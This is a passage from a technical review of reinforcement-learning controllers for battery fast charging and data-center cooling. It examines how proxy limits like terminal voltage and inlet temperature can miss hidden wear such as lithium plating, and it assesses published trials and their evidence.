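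Plants have also rarely relied on limits alone to make equipment last. AIChE attributes the long lives of refinery units to systematic inspections, repairs and better alloys, and recommends reviewing the limits after every major maintenance shutdown. Engineers plan inspections by assuming certain operating conditions until the shutdown after next, and the limits are meant to keep those assumptions valid. A policy that runs the plant at the edge of its limits can invalidate the inspection schedule without exceeding any limit. In the heat-ageing illustration, an inspection planned for year ten would come more than two years after the part had failed.

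## Charging batteries when lithium plating cannot be measured

Batteries are the easiest system in which to see how a learned controller can cause hidden damage. A simulator can take one cell from new to worn out under any charging rule and compute quantities that a real charger cannot measure, so researchers can compare the charger's readings with the damage. *Expansion Force‐Based Adaptive Multistage Constant Current Fast Charging with Lithium Plating Detection* identifies lithium plating as the main way that cells fail under fast charging. The usual proxy for a limit on plating is a limit on the voltage between the cell's terminals.

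### How lithium plates

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes in a liquid electrolyte, with a porous separator between them. The negative electrode, which battery engineers call the anode, is usually graphite. During charging, lithium ions leave the positive electrode, cross the electrolyte and reach the graphite. Each ion normally picks up an electron there and slips between the carbon layers, a process called intercalation. The lithium then spreads slowly towards the middle of each graphite particle.

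If lithium ions reach the graphite faster than the lithium can spread inward, the surface fills up and some lithium collects on the outside as metal. According to *Mechanistic Understanding of Lithium-Ion Adsorption, Intercalation, and Plating during Charging*, this happens especially at low temperatures and high charging rates. The metal can react with the electrolyte and thicken the film that covers the graphite, which uses up lithium the cell needs to store charge. It can also grow into needles called dendrites that short-circuit the cell and may set off uncontrolled heating.

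Lithium can plate onto a graphite anode when the potential at the graphite surface falls below 0 V, measured against lithium metal. *Onboard early detection and mitigation of lithium plating in fast-charging batteries* gives the anode's normal potential as 80 to 200 millivolts, so the margin is small even at rest. Charging lowers the potential, and more so at higher currents. The margin is also smaller in a cold cell, where ions move more slowly, and in a nearly full one, because graphite's potential falls as it takes up lithium.

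The name for this margin is the *anode overpotential*. Park, Pozzi and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Fast Charging of Li-Ion Batteries*, write it as

η = φ_s − φ_e − U

where φ_s is the potential of the graphite, φ_e is the potential of the electrolyte beside it, and U is the potential at which plating is in equilibrium, which they take as zero. They require η ≥ 0 at the edge of the anode next to the separator, where the current through the graphite can be highest during fast charging.

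The sign of the overpotential η indicates whether plating is possible, and the amount of metal that forms depends on how far η falls below zero and for how long. η is therefore much more closely related to the damage than any ordinary reading, but it does not measure the damage directly.

### What the terminal voltage leaves out

The terminal voltage is the difference between the potentials of the two electrodes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two cells both read 4.10 V while charging. In the first, the positive electrode is at 4.15 V against lithium metal and the graphite is at 0.05 V, so no lithium plates. In the second, the positive electrode is at 4.08 V and the graphite is at −0.02 V, so lithium can plate. A charger connected to the terminals cannot distinguish the two cells.

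Engineers need a third electrode as a fixed reference to measure the graphite's potential separately, and production cells don't have one. Even a reference electrode measures the potential only near one spot, and *Dynamic In‐Plane Heterogeneous and Inverted Response of Graphite* notes that plating is uneven across the graphite electrode in almost every cell.

Most chargers therefore rely on terminal voltage. The standard method, *constant-current constant-voltage* (CC-CV) charging, holds the current constant until the voltage rises to a limit, then holds the voltage there while the current falls as the cell fills. This gives some protection, because the current falls late in the charge, when the graphite is fullest and closest to plating.

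The current and the voltage limit usually stay the same throughout the cell's life, although the cell changes in ways such as growing internal resistance. In simulations by Yuan and colleagues, the overpotential under CC-CV charging stayed far below zero for longer in an aged cell than in a new one.

A third electrode allows a more direct method, constant-current constant-overpotential charging. The first phase is the same, but in the second the charger adjusts the current to keep η slightly above zero. This works in the laboratory, and much of the research on learned chargers has sought similar protection without the electrode.

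### What earlier learned chargers assumed

Wei, Quan and Wu (2022) describe their work in *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient-DRL Enabled Multiphysics-Constrained Fast Charging of Lithium-Ion Battery* as the first use of reinforcement learning for fast charging. Their policy used the terminal voltage, the *state of charge* (how full the cell is) and the temperature at the cell's centre. A charger cannot measure the last two directly, so a Kalman filter estimated them from the voltage and the surface temperature. To account for ageing, the reward used a formula that calculates capacity loss from current, temperature and the charge passed so far.

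That formula has no term for plating, which gets worse in the cold. The ageing it models speeds up with heat, so training on it gives a policy little incentive to charge a cold cell gently.

Park and colleagues trained two versions of a charger on a detailed simulated cell. The first received the cell's whole internal state, compressed from hundreds of values into five, and was penalized whenever the overpotential η fell below zero. The second received only voltage, temperature and state of charge, and its reward used a 4.2 V limit instead of the overpotential limit. At 25 °C, charging from 20% to 80% took 20 minutes with the first version and 23.5 minutes with the second.

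Park and colleagues call the voltage limit the more conservative of the two. For their cell it was, so charging without the missing measurement took longer. This isn't true of every cell. In Yuan and colleagues' simulations, CC-CV charging stopped at a lower voltage, 4.13 V, and the overpotential still fell to about −0.1 V in a typical charge.

Park and colleagues also simulated an ageing cell by raising one of its internal resistances every 100 cycles, up to 1,000 cycles. A fixed policy broke the voltage and temperature limits as the resistance grew. A policy that kept learning did better, but its charging time rose from 23 to 40 minutes. The resistance followed the same schedule however the policy charged, so the test shows how well a policy controls an ageing cell but not whether its charging causes the ageing.

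In *Constant Overpotential Fast Charging for Lithium-Ion Battery with Twin Delayed DDPG Algorithm* (2022), Yang, Wei and Du estimated the overpotential with an electrochemical model and trained a policy to keep it in a safe range. They report faster charging and less plating than with CC-CV. Because the model replaces a missing sensor, the protection depends on the model's accuracy. If the cell ages but the model's parameters stay the same, the policy can keep the estimated overpotential above zero while the real one falls below it and lithium plates.

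Some later studies use the hidden quantity only during training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (2025), the policy uses only state of charge, voltage, temperature, the previous current and the time step. The reward subtracts the capacity lost in each step, which is available in a simulator but not from a real charger. In *A Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning Approach for Degradation-Aware Long-Term Charging Optimization in Batteries* (2025), the policy makes one decision per charge over a simulated life of 100 cycles. It learned to lower the current as the positive electrode lost active material.

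### A charger trained over a whole battery life

The charger from Yuan and colleagues has been tested more thoroughly for hidden damage than these, because they ran each method until the simulated cell wore out and recorded the plating throughout. The cell is an LG M50, a commercial 5 ampere-hour (Ah) cell that a current of 5 A would fill in an hour.

In each cycle, the charging method under test takes the cell from 20% to 80% charge. The simulator then discharges the cell, lets it rest for an hour and repeats the cycle until the cell's state of health (SoH) falls to 80%. Cell life is the number of *equivalent full cycles* (EFCs), the total charge put into the cell divided by its capacity when new.

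Every 20 seconds, the policy receives the terminal voltage V, the state of charge (SoC) and an estimate of SoH, and sets a current I between 0 and 10 A. The reward for each step is

r = − 2·|0.8 − SoC| − 5·max(0, V − V_soft) − [0.55·(I/5)^1.5 + 0.05·ρ] − 0.15·|ΔI|

- The first term penalizes every step in which the cell is short of 80%, so it encourages fast charging.
- The second penalizes voltage above a soft limit, V_soft, which changes as the cell ages.
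- The third, in square brackets, is the health term. It penalizes high current, and it penalizes ρ, the recent rate of ageing relative to a cell that would last 600 cycles.
- The fourth penalizes abrupt changes ΔI in the current.

At the end of a charge, the agent receives a bonus for reaching 80% and penalties for stopping early or running out of time. Hard limits outside the reward keep the current at or below 10 A and end the charge if the voltage reaches 4.5 V.

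The charger accounts for the overpotential through V_soft. Yuan and colleagues charged the simulated cell at constant overpotential for its whole life and recorded the highest voltage of each charge to build a table of voltage against SoH. The charger can look up a voltage in this table, so it needs no third electrode. In an experiment on real three-electrode cells of a different type, the voltage also rose with age.

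This translation loses information, because each voltage in the table comes from a charge that was tapering towards 80%. In the paper's simple circuit model, the cell's resting voltage rises by 0.5 V from empty to full, and its resistance is 0.06 ohms. At 50% charge the resting voltage is 0.15 V lower than at 80%, so the same terminal voltage corresponds to an extra 0.15/0.06 = 2.5 A. The graphite also has a larger margin against plating at 50%, but the table does not show whether it is large enough for the extra current.

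The health term is also mostly a penalty on current. At 9 A the current part is 1.33 per step, while the ageing part cannot exceed 0.15. The policy also has little control over the ageing part, because ρ compares SoH estimates from the ends of the last 15 or 20 charges and stays constant during a charge. The effective horizon is 67 minutes, which covers fewer than three charges, so most of the effect of current on ρ comes too late to change the return much. If the return stops at the end of each charge, as it normally does when each charge is a training episode, a constant penalty per step gives the policy a slight incentive to finish sooner.

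### Lifetimes without a broken limit

In the main tests, the SoH estimate had 2% noise. Yuan and colleagues compared two ways of smoothing it. One is an exponential moving average, which adds 2% of each new reading to 98% of the old estimate. The other is a Kalman filter, which ended up giving new readings even less weight.

| Method | Average charging time (minutes) | Life (EFCs) | Compared with CC-CV |
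|---|---|---|---|
| CC-CV, 9 A up to 4.13 V | 26.2 | 902 | |
| CC-CV with a voltage limit that follows SoH | 24.5 | 873 | −3% |
| Three-stage current rule | 26.9 | 1,074 | +19% |
| Model predictive control | 23.1 | 875 | −3% |
| Learned, unfiltered SoH, no health or smoothness term | 24.9 | 679 | −25% |
| Learned, moving average, no health or smoothness term | 24.8 | 1,017 | +13% |
| Learned, moving average, full reward | 26.0 | 1,096 | +21% |
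| Learned, Kalman filter, full reward | 26.0 | 1,071 | +19% |

The policy with unfiltered state of health (SoH) wore the cell out after 679 equivalent full cycles, a quarter sooner than constant-current constant-voltage (CC-CV) charging, and saved 79 seconds per charge. Yuan and colleagues count only cycles in which the cell reached 80% charge without breaking a hard limit, so an alarm at 4.5 V would not have warned of the early ageing.

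With the same two reward terms and a moving average filter, battery life rose to 1,017 equivalent full cycles, so the filter seems to explain most of the difference. The paper suggests that noise in the state of health (SoH) corrupted the reward during training. An error in SoH shifts V_soft, so the policy could get different penalties for the same voltage.

The improvement from 1,017 to 1,096 with the full reward is less certain, because each lifetime in the table comes from one trained policy. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the Kalman version's training five times, the lifetimes averaged 1,018 EFCs with a standard deviation of 92, and charging times averaged 26.4 minutes with a standard deviation of 3.7. The average lifetime is 13% longer than with CC-CV, rather than 19%. A policy one standard deviation below that average would give a lifetime of 927 EFCs, hardly better than CC-CV.

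The three-stage rule involves no learning. It charges at 9 A up to 40%, at 7 A up to 60% and at 4 A up to 80%, regardless of SoH. It achieved 1,074 EFCs, more than the average of the five learned policies, but took about half a minute longer to charge. A learned charger should have to beat a rule like this, because comparing it only with CC-CV makes learning look more necessary than it is.

Two methods adapted the voltage limit to the cell's state of health without learning: CC-CV with a moving limit and model predictive control. Both charged faster than standard CC-CV but wore the cell out slightly sooner. The soft limit rises as the cell ages, which allows more current in an old cell. A proxy limit that follows the cell's condition can therefore still allow more damage if nothing else restrains the current.

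By the end of its life, the cell charged by the Kalman version had lost 0.889 Ah to plating, compared with 0.907 Ah for the cell charged with CC-CV. The totals are close because both cells had reached the same SoH, and plating was by far the largest cause of lost capacity. Per EFC, the Kalman version's cell lost 0.83 mAh to plating, 17% less than the 1.01 mAh lost under CC-CV.

The Kalman version also charged quickly when the cell was new and more slowly as SoH fell from 90% to 80%. The fixed rules charged faster as the cell aged, because an aged cell has less capacity to fill. Yuan and colleagues attribute the Kalman version's slowdown to the long horizon of its objective, which is doubtful because the effective horizon is only 67 minutes. SoH is one of the policy's inputs and the training cells aged, so the policy may instead have learned which currents lead to penalties within a single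 charge at each age.

### Removing one reward term at a time

Yuan and colleagues used an *ablation* to find out what each reward term does. They set one term to zero, trained again and compared the results. Each row below gives the mean and standard deviation across three separately trained policies.

| Reward | Life (EFCs) | Charging time (minutes) | Peak voltage (V) | Lowest anode overpotential (V) |
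|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 1,037 ± 96 | 26.9 ± 4.4 | 4.261 ± 0.067 | −0.120 ± 0.014 |
| No health term | 913 ± 50 | 22.3 ± 1.9 | 4.260 ± 0.087 | −0.121 ± 0.015 |
| No voltage term | 1,011 ± 166 | 26.5 ± 5.8 | 4.293 ± 0.035 | −0.139 ± 0.028 |
| No smoothness term | 1,138 ± 93 | 28.3 ± 1.0 | 4.212 ± 0.024 | −0.099 ± 0.026 |

Without the first term, which rewards progress towards 80%, none of the policies ever finished a charge.

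Removing the health term cut average life by 12%. Average peak voltage changed by only about a thousandth of a volt. Lowering the hard limit from 4.3 V to 4.2 V would not have separated the policies with the term from those without it, since both averages are within the first limit and over the second. The lowest overpotential, which a real charger could not measure, was also almost the same. Both figures describe only the worst moment, while plating accumulates throughout every charge. The policies without the health term finished charging in 17% less time, which requires an average current about a fifth higher.

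Ranking controllers by peak voltage can put them in the wrong order for battery life. The policies with the full reward peaked at 4.26 V on average, and their batteries lasted 1,037 equivalent full cycles. CC-CV never exceeded 4.13 V, but its batteries lasted 902.

In this experiment, battery life increased with charging time across all four configurations. Chargers already log charging time, so an operator who sees it drop after a software update has a reason to look closer. Charging time does not measure damage, though. The Kalman version took about as long per charge as CC-CV, but the battery lasted longer.

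The same ordering makes the ablation harder to interpret. The health term may protect the cell only by slowing the charge, in which case the 12% is a result of faster charging, and some owners would accept it to save time. Separating the term's effect from that of charging speed would require comparing policies with and without the term that charge equally fast.

Three runs per configuration is also a very small sample. On the published figures, Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, gives a p-value of about 0.14 for the 124-EFC difference, so a gap that large would appear about one time in seven even if the health term had no effect on life. Yuan and colleagues treat the ablation as descriptive. The ablation is good evidence that similar peak readings can occur with different lifetimes, but weaker evidence that the health term caused the difference.

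Removing the smoothness term lengthened average life by 10%, though charging took 5% longer. A designer might add such a term to protect the equipment, but here it may have increased wear.

### Limits of the simulation

The simulation holds the cell at a constant temperature, assuming that a separate system heats and cools it. This leaves out cold charging, when plating is worst. In tests by Park and colleagues, the main constraint on the current was the temperature limit at 25 °C and the overpotential limit at 15 °C. A policy that doesn't take temperature as an input cannot switch between these limits as the temperature changes. Yuan and colleagues restrict their conclusions to near-constant temperature and say that other conditions need a new model, retraining and separate validation.

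The ageing also comes from a model. Earlier experiments had checked the LG M50 model's electrical behaviour against real discharge curves, but Yuan and colleagues note that this does not validate every ageing parameter or the predicted lifetimes. All methods ran on the same model, so an error in it should affect their ranking less than their absolute lifetimes. The ranking could still change if real plating responds differently to current, or if some plated lithium becomes usable again, which the model does not allow. The model also describes a single cell with no variation across the face of its electrodes. A car's battery has many cells, and the weakest may plate even when the average cell does not.

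Noise in SoH mattered less than might be expected once a filter was in place. With 5% noise, five Kalman policies averaged 1,129 EFCs, more than with 2%, although the difference was not statistically significant. Lifetimes also stayed above 1,000 EFCs when the trained policies received SoH estimates that were biased by 1%, had correlated errors and arrived only once per cycle. However, the policies received the exact state of charge in all these tests, whereas real estimates of it drift.

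Finally, neither the soft voltage limit nor the reward prevents plating, and Yuan and colleagues do not claim that they do.

### Tests on real cells

Wei and colleagues tested their charger on real lithium iron phosphate cells for 100 cycles. The cells lost 0.88% of their capacity with the learned policy, which took 926 seconds for a full charge. They lost 0.86% with model predictive control, which took 1,054 seconds, and 1.01% with very fast CC-CV charging, which took 914 seconds. The learned policy was almost as fast as CC-CV and aged the cells about as little as model predictive control.

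Wei and colleagues calculate a 14.8% longer life than with CC-CV from the ratio of these figures, 1.01 to 0.88. This calculation assumes that the cells keep ageing in the same proportion until they wear out, but plating can accelerate late in life, and 100 cycles are weak evidence that the proportion will hold. The measured difference is only 0.13 percentage points, with one figure for each method, and ordinary variation between cells might produce as much (a later section covers how long a trial has to run). The ageing formula used in training ranked the three methods correctly, but it predicted losses of 1.17% to 1.27% and less than half the measured gap between the learned policy and CC-CV.

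Other groups have also run experiments. *Machine learning-based fast charging of lithium-ion battery* (2023) trained a policy on a simplified electrochemical and thermal model and tested it on practical cells. It reports a cycle life about 75% longer than with a commonly used charging rule at similar speed. That gain is several times larger than the others here, but it depends heavily on how much the comparison rule damages the cells. *Enabling Safety-Enhanced fast charging of electric vehicles* (2023) also includes charging experiments and reports faster charging within electrical and thermal limits, but staying within those limits does not show whether the cells suffered hidden damage.

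Zhong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Health-Aware Charging Regulation in Lithium-Ion Batteries*, limit two hidden quantities during training: the plating current and the mechanical stress that cracks electrode particles. They report that, in experiments, batteries aged less than with conventional methods. Limiting both is sensible, because a charger that avoids only plating could shift the damage to cracking.

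Yuan and colleagues did not test their reported lifetimes on physical batteries. Chalmers University of Technology's *AI extends EV battery lifetime by nearly 23 percent* reported that an earlier version of the charger extended battery life by 22.9% in simulation, and named a trial on physical batteries as the next step. The 2026 paper again used real cells only to study how the cut-off voltage changes with age.

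### Chargers in commercial use

No learned charging policy is known to be in commercial use in vehicles. The nearest products adapt the current to the cell's state but calculate it from a physical model. Breathe sells software that simulates the inside of the battery on the car's own electronics. Ingenia's *Breathe’s charging software is unlocking faster charging, longer-lived EV batteries* reports that it lets the Volvo ES90 charge 38% faster without extra hardware. The upgraded Polestar 3 also uses the software, which BESTmag describes as a live simulation that adjusts charging to temperature, state of charge and cell type.

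According to Autocar's *The software slashing EV charge times without harming batteries*, the software takes battery health into account to avoid plating. Like the charger of Yang, Wei and Du, it uses a model in place of the missing electrode, so it has the same weakness if the model drifts from the cell. But an engineer can compare the model's estimate of the hidden state with diagnostic tests on batteries in use, whereas a policy that maps voltage, state of charge and SoH directly to a current produces no such estimate. The published results for these cars give charging speeds but no comparable figures for the claims of longer battery life.

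Marketing can blur the distinction between learned and model-based control. Telematics Wire's *Electra Vehicles unveils AI "Brain" that makes batteries smarter and longer lasting* (2026), a company press release, announces the successful validation of an "AI-driven" battery management system. Such a system could use machine learning to estimate battery health and still set the charging current by conventional rules.

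Reinforcement learning research on grid storage has tended to address when to store and sell energy as prices change, rather than how to charge the batteries. None of the charging studies above reports a deployment in grid storage.

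## Cooling buildings and data centers

Learned controllers have run real cooling equipment for weeks or months, whereas most of the battery lifetimes in the previous section came from simulation. But a chiller should last decades, and none of the trials below ran long enough to wear one out. They measured energy use and temperatures, so the effect on the equipment has to be inferred from how each controller behaved.

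### How the heat gets out

In a large building, chilled water runs through coils in the ventilation system, cooling the air and condensing some of its moisture. The warmed water then returns to the *chiller plant*. A chiller works like a refrigerator. Its compressor drives a refrigerant that moves heat from the chilled water into a second loop, the condenser water. Pumps send the condenser water to outdoor cooling towers, where fans blow air past it and some of the water evaporates, carrying the heat away. In cold weather, some plants can switch off the compressors and rely on the outdoor air alone, which engineers call free cooling.

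Much of the potential saving comes from trade-offs between these machines. Running the tower fans harder uses more electricity, but it makes the condenser water colder, which reduces the compressor's work.

A data center can use the same water loops to cool the air for its servers. Air handlers, each with a fan, a cooling coil and a water valve, blow cold air into a *cold aisle* in front of the server racks. The air passes through the servers into a *hot aisle* behind them and returns to the air handlers. Some data centers have no chillers and blow outdoor air through the server rooms, and others pump liquid coolant through the computer cabinets.

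A policy can set water temperatures, flows and the number of machines running in the plant, as well as fan speeds and valve openings on the server floor. The limits apply to readings such as chilled-water temperature, cold-aisle temperature, humidity and the difference in air pressure between the aisles.

### The DeepMind, Google and Trane trials

Luo and colleagues tested their controller on the chiller plant of a university campus and on that of a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At one site, its twelve settings included the water temperature of each of three chillers (between 40 and 52 °F, or about 4 and 11 °C), the cooling tower temperature, the condenser water flow, and the number of chillers, towers and pumps in use. Every five minutes, the controller chose a combination in four steps:

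1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations that satisfied all 59 limits on actions.
2. For each one, ten neural networks predicted the average power use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value of each of 24 limited readings.
3. It discarded every combination for which a predicted reading, plus a margin of one standard deviation across the ten networks, would break a limit.
4. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding one standard deviation as a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of steps it instead tried a promising combination on which the networks disagreed, to gather data.

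This design guarantees that the controller stays within the limits on actions, but not the limits on readings. In the trials, it stayed within the limits on readings most of the time, about as often as the old rules did.

The ten networks in the ensemble start from different random weights, so they tend to disagree where data are sparse, and this disagreement helps identify some of the unreliable predictions. However, the networks can all make the same mistake. Early versions of the model often predicted much the same readings whatever the controller did, because the old rules had hardly varied many of the settings in the training data. Step 3 is useless with such a model. The engineers found the fault by checking the predictions against a few dozen known relationships, for example that two chillers use more power than one when the building needs little cooling. They fixed it by selecting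 the model's inputs by hand and training only on data from the learned controller, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much data.

Writing the limits down was difficult too. Facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. Several times, the old rules took an action that the learned controller was forbidden to take, and the engineers relaxed the limit. Relaxing limits this way makes sense for energy but is riskier for wear, because an action that is harmless when the old rules take it occasionally may cause damage when an optimizer takes it all day.

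The old rules controlled the system by default until an operator flipped a switch to let the learned controller take over. Control returned to the rules automatically if a reading broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or if no permitted action was left. Neither trigger depended on the condition of the machines. Either side could also end the learned control by hand, and an operator then had to flip the switch again to resume it.

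To measure the savings, the engineers alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site. They excluded data from the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting them by the time spent in each group. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

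These figures were measured with unusual care for this field. The engineers had retuned the old rules before the trials, so the saving compared with an average plant may be larger. But the trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, and the savings were greatest at low loads and in cool weather, so they would probably be smaller in a hot summer.

Alternating the controllers by day works very well for comparing energy use, but it makes wear hard to compare. Both controllers ran the same machines, so an inspection at the end could not have separated the damage each one caused. Comparing the number of equipment starts on the two kinds of day would have worked better, and anyone with the logs can do this because they record when equipment is on or off. Luo and colleagues report energy use and how well the controller stayed within its limits, but not the number of starts.

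*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists the trials among real-world deployments of reinforcement learning. It also lists a system that controls heating and cooling at the network sites of the telecommunications company TELUS, where cooling equipment uses about 40% of the energy.

### Google's announcements of 2016 and 2018

The best-known result in this field is older and less well documented. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. One set predicted the site's *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by that of its computers. Two more sets predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended setting would not break a limit. In a live test, the recommendations cut cooling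 energy by 40%. As evidence, Evans and Gao showed a graph of a typical test day, with the recommendations switched on and then off.

Two years later, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) described a new system that applied its settings directly, every five minutes, in several Google data centers. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence, and the remaining actions had to satisfy two separate sets of limits, one in the cloud and one on site. The electricity needed per unit of cooling was 12% below the historical baseline at launch and about 30% below it nine months later.

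Comparing a controller's performance with historical data gives weaker evidence than alternating it with the baseline controller from day to day. Fouling makes a chiller less efficient over months to years, and Luo and colleagues note that cleaning restores the efficiency at once. In a historical comparison, a recent cleaning can therefore make the controller look better than it is, and new fouling can hide a real gain.

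Neither announcement uses the term "reinforcement learning". The 2016 system fits the term poorly because it only learned to predict from past records, and people made the decisions. The 2018 system fits better because it chose its own actions. Luo and colleagues, who call their own method reinforcement learning, also describe the core of that method as similar to the one used in Google's data centers. But Google published few details at the time, so the label rests mostly on this later description. The stated objective of both systems was to save energy, and neither announcement reports any measurement of wear.

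The operators said they had learned from the 2016 system to spread the cooling load over more machines. This saves power because the power a fan needs grows roughly with the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed and need 2 × (1/2)³, or a quarter, of the power. A plant that used to rest its spare machines now runs them too, so each machine runs for more hours under a lighter load. This reduces wear on parts that wear with load but increases it on parts that wear with running time.

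### Fans and valves on the server floor

Google also tried a more conventional method. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) controlled the fans and valves of dozens of air handlers in a large data center. They call the method model-based reinforcement learning, but only the model is learned. The controller varied the fans and valves at random within a safe range for three hours and fitted a linear model to the results. It then used ordinary model predictive control (MPC), replanning every 30 seconds. A model trained on a week of records from the existing PID controllers led to costlier control than the model trained on three hours of experiments, because the PID controllers had kept conditions too steady to learn from.

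The new controller cost 6% less to run than the PID controllers when it regulated the same temperatures, and 9% less when it regulated the cold aisle directly. Some later papers give a larger figure, such as the 17.9% cost reduction reported in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026). That figure is a reduction in the score the controller was minimizing, not in money spent. The tests were also short, with each version of MPC running for about a day and PID control for a week.

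Lazic and colleagues took a rare precaution against wear by limiting how far a fan or valve could move in one step, since large changes "may degrade hardware over time". But they did not limit total movement, and at one command every 30 seconds, a valve can still make 2,880 small movements a day. They also aimed to operate close to the upper bounds on temperature and pressure, and attributed part of the potential saving to running at slightly higher values. This reduces a safety margin that may have been protecting the servers.

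The strongest production test of offline reinforcement learning comes from Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in a commercial data center in China. The policy set the fan speed and valve opening of up to 11 air handlers per room every five minutes. Its reward was

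r = r₀ − β₁·Σ f³ − β₂·Σ ln(1 + exp(T_c − ρ_T)) − β₃·Σ o − β₄·Σ ln(1 + exp(T_l − ρ_L))

where f is a fan's speed, o is a valve's opening, T_c is a cold-aisle temperature and T_l is the temperature of the air leaving an air handler. The thresholds are ρ_T and ρ_L, the β terms are weights, and r₀ is a constant that keeps the reward positive.

The logarithmic terms start to grow before a temperature reaches its limit, unlike a plain penalty for breaking the limit. Before weighting, the penalty for one sensor is 0.05 at 3°C below the limit, 0.31 at 1°C below and 0.69 at the limit. This gives the policy a reason to keep some distance from the limit. But the reward has no term for the movement of the fans and valves or for their wear.

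Over 2,000 hours of operation in 2024, no cold aisle exceeded its limit, and Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14% to 21%. These percentages are reductions in the ratio of air-handler energy to server energy, which leaves out the chillers and cooling towers. In the room with the largest saving, 21% amounts to about 5 kilowatts, while the servers drew more than 550 kilowatts. The 21% figure also compares the policy on a day in November with PID control in May. In a fairer test on four air handlers, the policy ran for two weeks and PID control for the next two. The policy used less energy at every level of server load.

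In a separate 48-hour comparison, the policy ran the fans more slowly than PID control did and avoided a burst of drastic adjustments that occurred under PID control. But it adjusted its fans throughout, while several fans under PID control held nearly the same speed for long periods. To smooth the commands, the system averaged each one with the four before it. Without inspection data, nobody can say whether the lower speeds or the more frequent speed changes matter more for the fans' life. Two thousand hours, or 83 days, is too short for most such wear to show.

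### Meta, and the position in 2026

Meta has used reinforcement learning in data centers cooled by outdoor air since 2021. Its article *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy that trains in a physics-based simulator and sets only the supply airflow, while separate control loops handle temperature and humidity. At one pilot region, the policy cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average over a couple of years. When the article was published, Meta was extending the system to its other existing data centers. A pilot of that length could reveal changes in hardware failures, but Meta reported only energy, water and temperature results.

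Less airflow may also shift wear to the servers, including their small internal fans. Lazic and colleagues regulated the pressure between the aisles partly to reduce the load on those fans. If a policy saves energy on the building's fans but the server fans speed up to compensate, the extra electricity counts as computer energy. PUE then looks even better, because computer energy is its denominator. Operators could detect the shift from the total electricity bill or the speed of the server fans.

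None of the six systems discussed so far has a published measurement of equipment wear. They differ in how their savings were measured and in whether they had any restriction that would also reduce wear.

| System | Reported result | Compared with | Restriction that may reduce wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Gao | 40% less cooling energy | Recommendations switched off | None described |
| Gasparik and colleagues | 12%, later about 30%, less electricity per unit of cooling | Period before automatic control | Narrowed operating range |
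| Lazic and colleagues | 6% to 9% lower running cost | A week of PID control | Limit on each change of fan or valve |
| Luo and colleagues | 9% and 13% less plant energy | Old rules on alternate days | Limit on how often chillers switch |
| Zhan and colleagues | 14% to 21% less air-handler energy per unit of server energy | PID control on other days | Averaging of commands |
| Meta | 20% less fan energy, 4% less water | Existing control | None described |

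Research has since produced many more algorithms than field results. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a September 2026 review, concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept up with increasingly sophisticated methods.

Some commercial products have meanwhile moved towards advising operators rather than controlling equipment. Jim Gao, who co-wrote both of Google's announcements, now runs Phaidra. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the data center operator Aligned began deploying Phaidra's Prism system across its sites in October 2026. Prism monitors data from the building and electrical systems, looks for early signs of faults and answers operators' questions. It is read-only, so it cannot wear out a pump by itself, though an operator could do so by following bad advice from it. It might also catch some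 damage early, if the damage affects the readings.

### Starts and stops

A large motor connected directly to the mains draws several times its normal current as it starts, which heats the windings. In a compressor, the bearings may also run briefly with too little oil. Variable-speed drives reduce the current surge, but some starting wear remains. Control systems usually limit this wear indirectly by enforcing a minimum time between starts.

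Luo and colleagues allowed each chiller to switch on and off no more than once every two hours. This prevents rapid cycling but still permits 12 starts a day. Suppose a manufacturer designed a chiller for four starts a day over 20 years, or 29,200 in all. A controller that started it 12 times a day would reach that number in less than seven years.

The learned model could not do this in the trials, because hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run. The engineers kept that decision separate because switching off a chiller safely requires a forecast of the next two hours, and the model looked only 15 minutes ahead. They also left the order in which chillers take turns to the existing controls, because the site's rules for sharing running time among the machines extend over several weeks. Both choices kept the model from making decisions whose slow consequences it could not predict,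 which is sensible for any controller with a short horizon.

The model did choose how many pumps and cooling towers ran, and it used 5% of its steps, about 14 a day, to explore. Luo and colleagues describe no minimum running time for this equipment, although some of the 59 limits on actions may have set one.

### Heat and temperature swings in electronics

Steady heat ages server components, and repeated temperature swings fatigue the solder joints because chips and circuit boards expand by different amounts. The standard proxy for this damage, an upper limit on the temperature of the air entering a server, addresses heat aging much better than solder fatigue.

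ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, published relative failure rates for servers running at a steady temperature, which operators still encounter in older guidance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2020) quotes a factor of 1.61 for servers at 37.5 °C compared with 20 °C. If 1.25% of hard disks fail each year at 20 °C, about 2% fail at 37.5 °C, which means 200 replacements a year instead of 125 in a data center with 10,000 disks. Le and colleagues consider such an increase small, and it may well cost less than the cooling it saves, but an operator can't know that unless someone counts the failed disks.

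Heat can age servers without slowing them down, so performance is a poor warning of ageing. Le and colleagues ran servers from four manufacturers in a test facility in Singapore for 18 months and found no loss of computing performance with supply air up to 37 °C.

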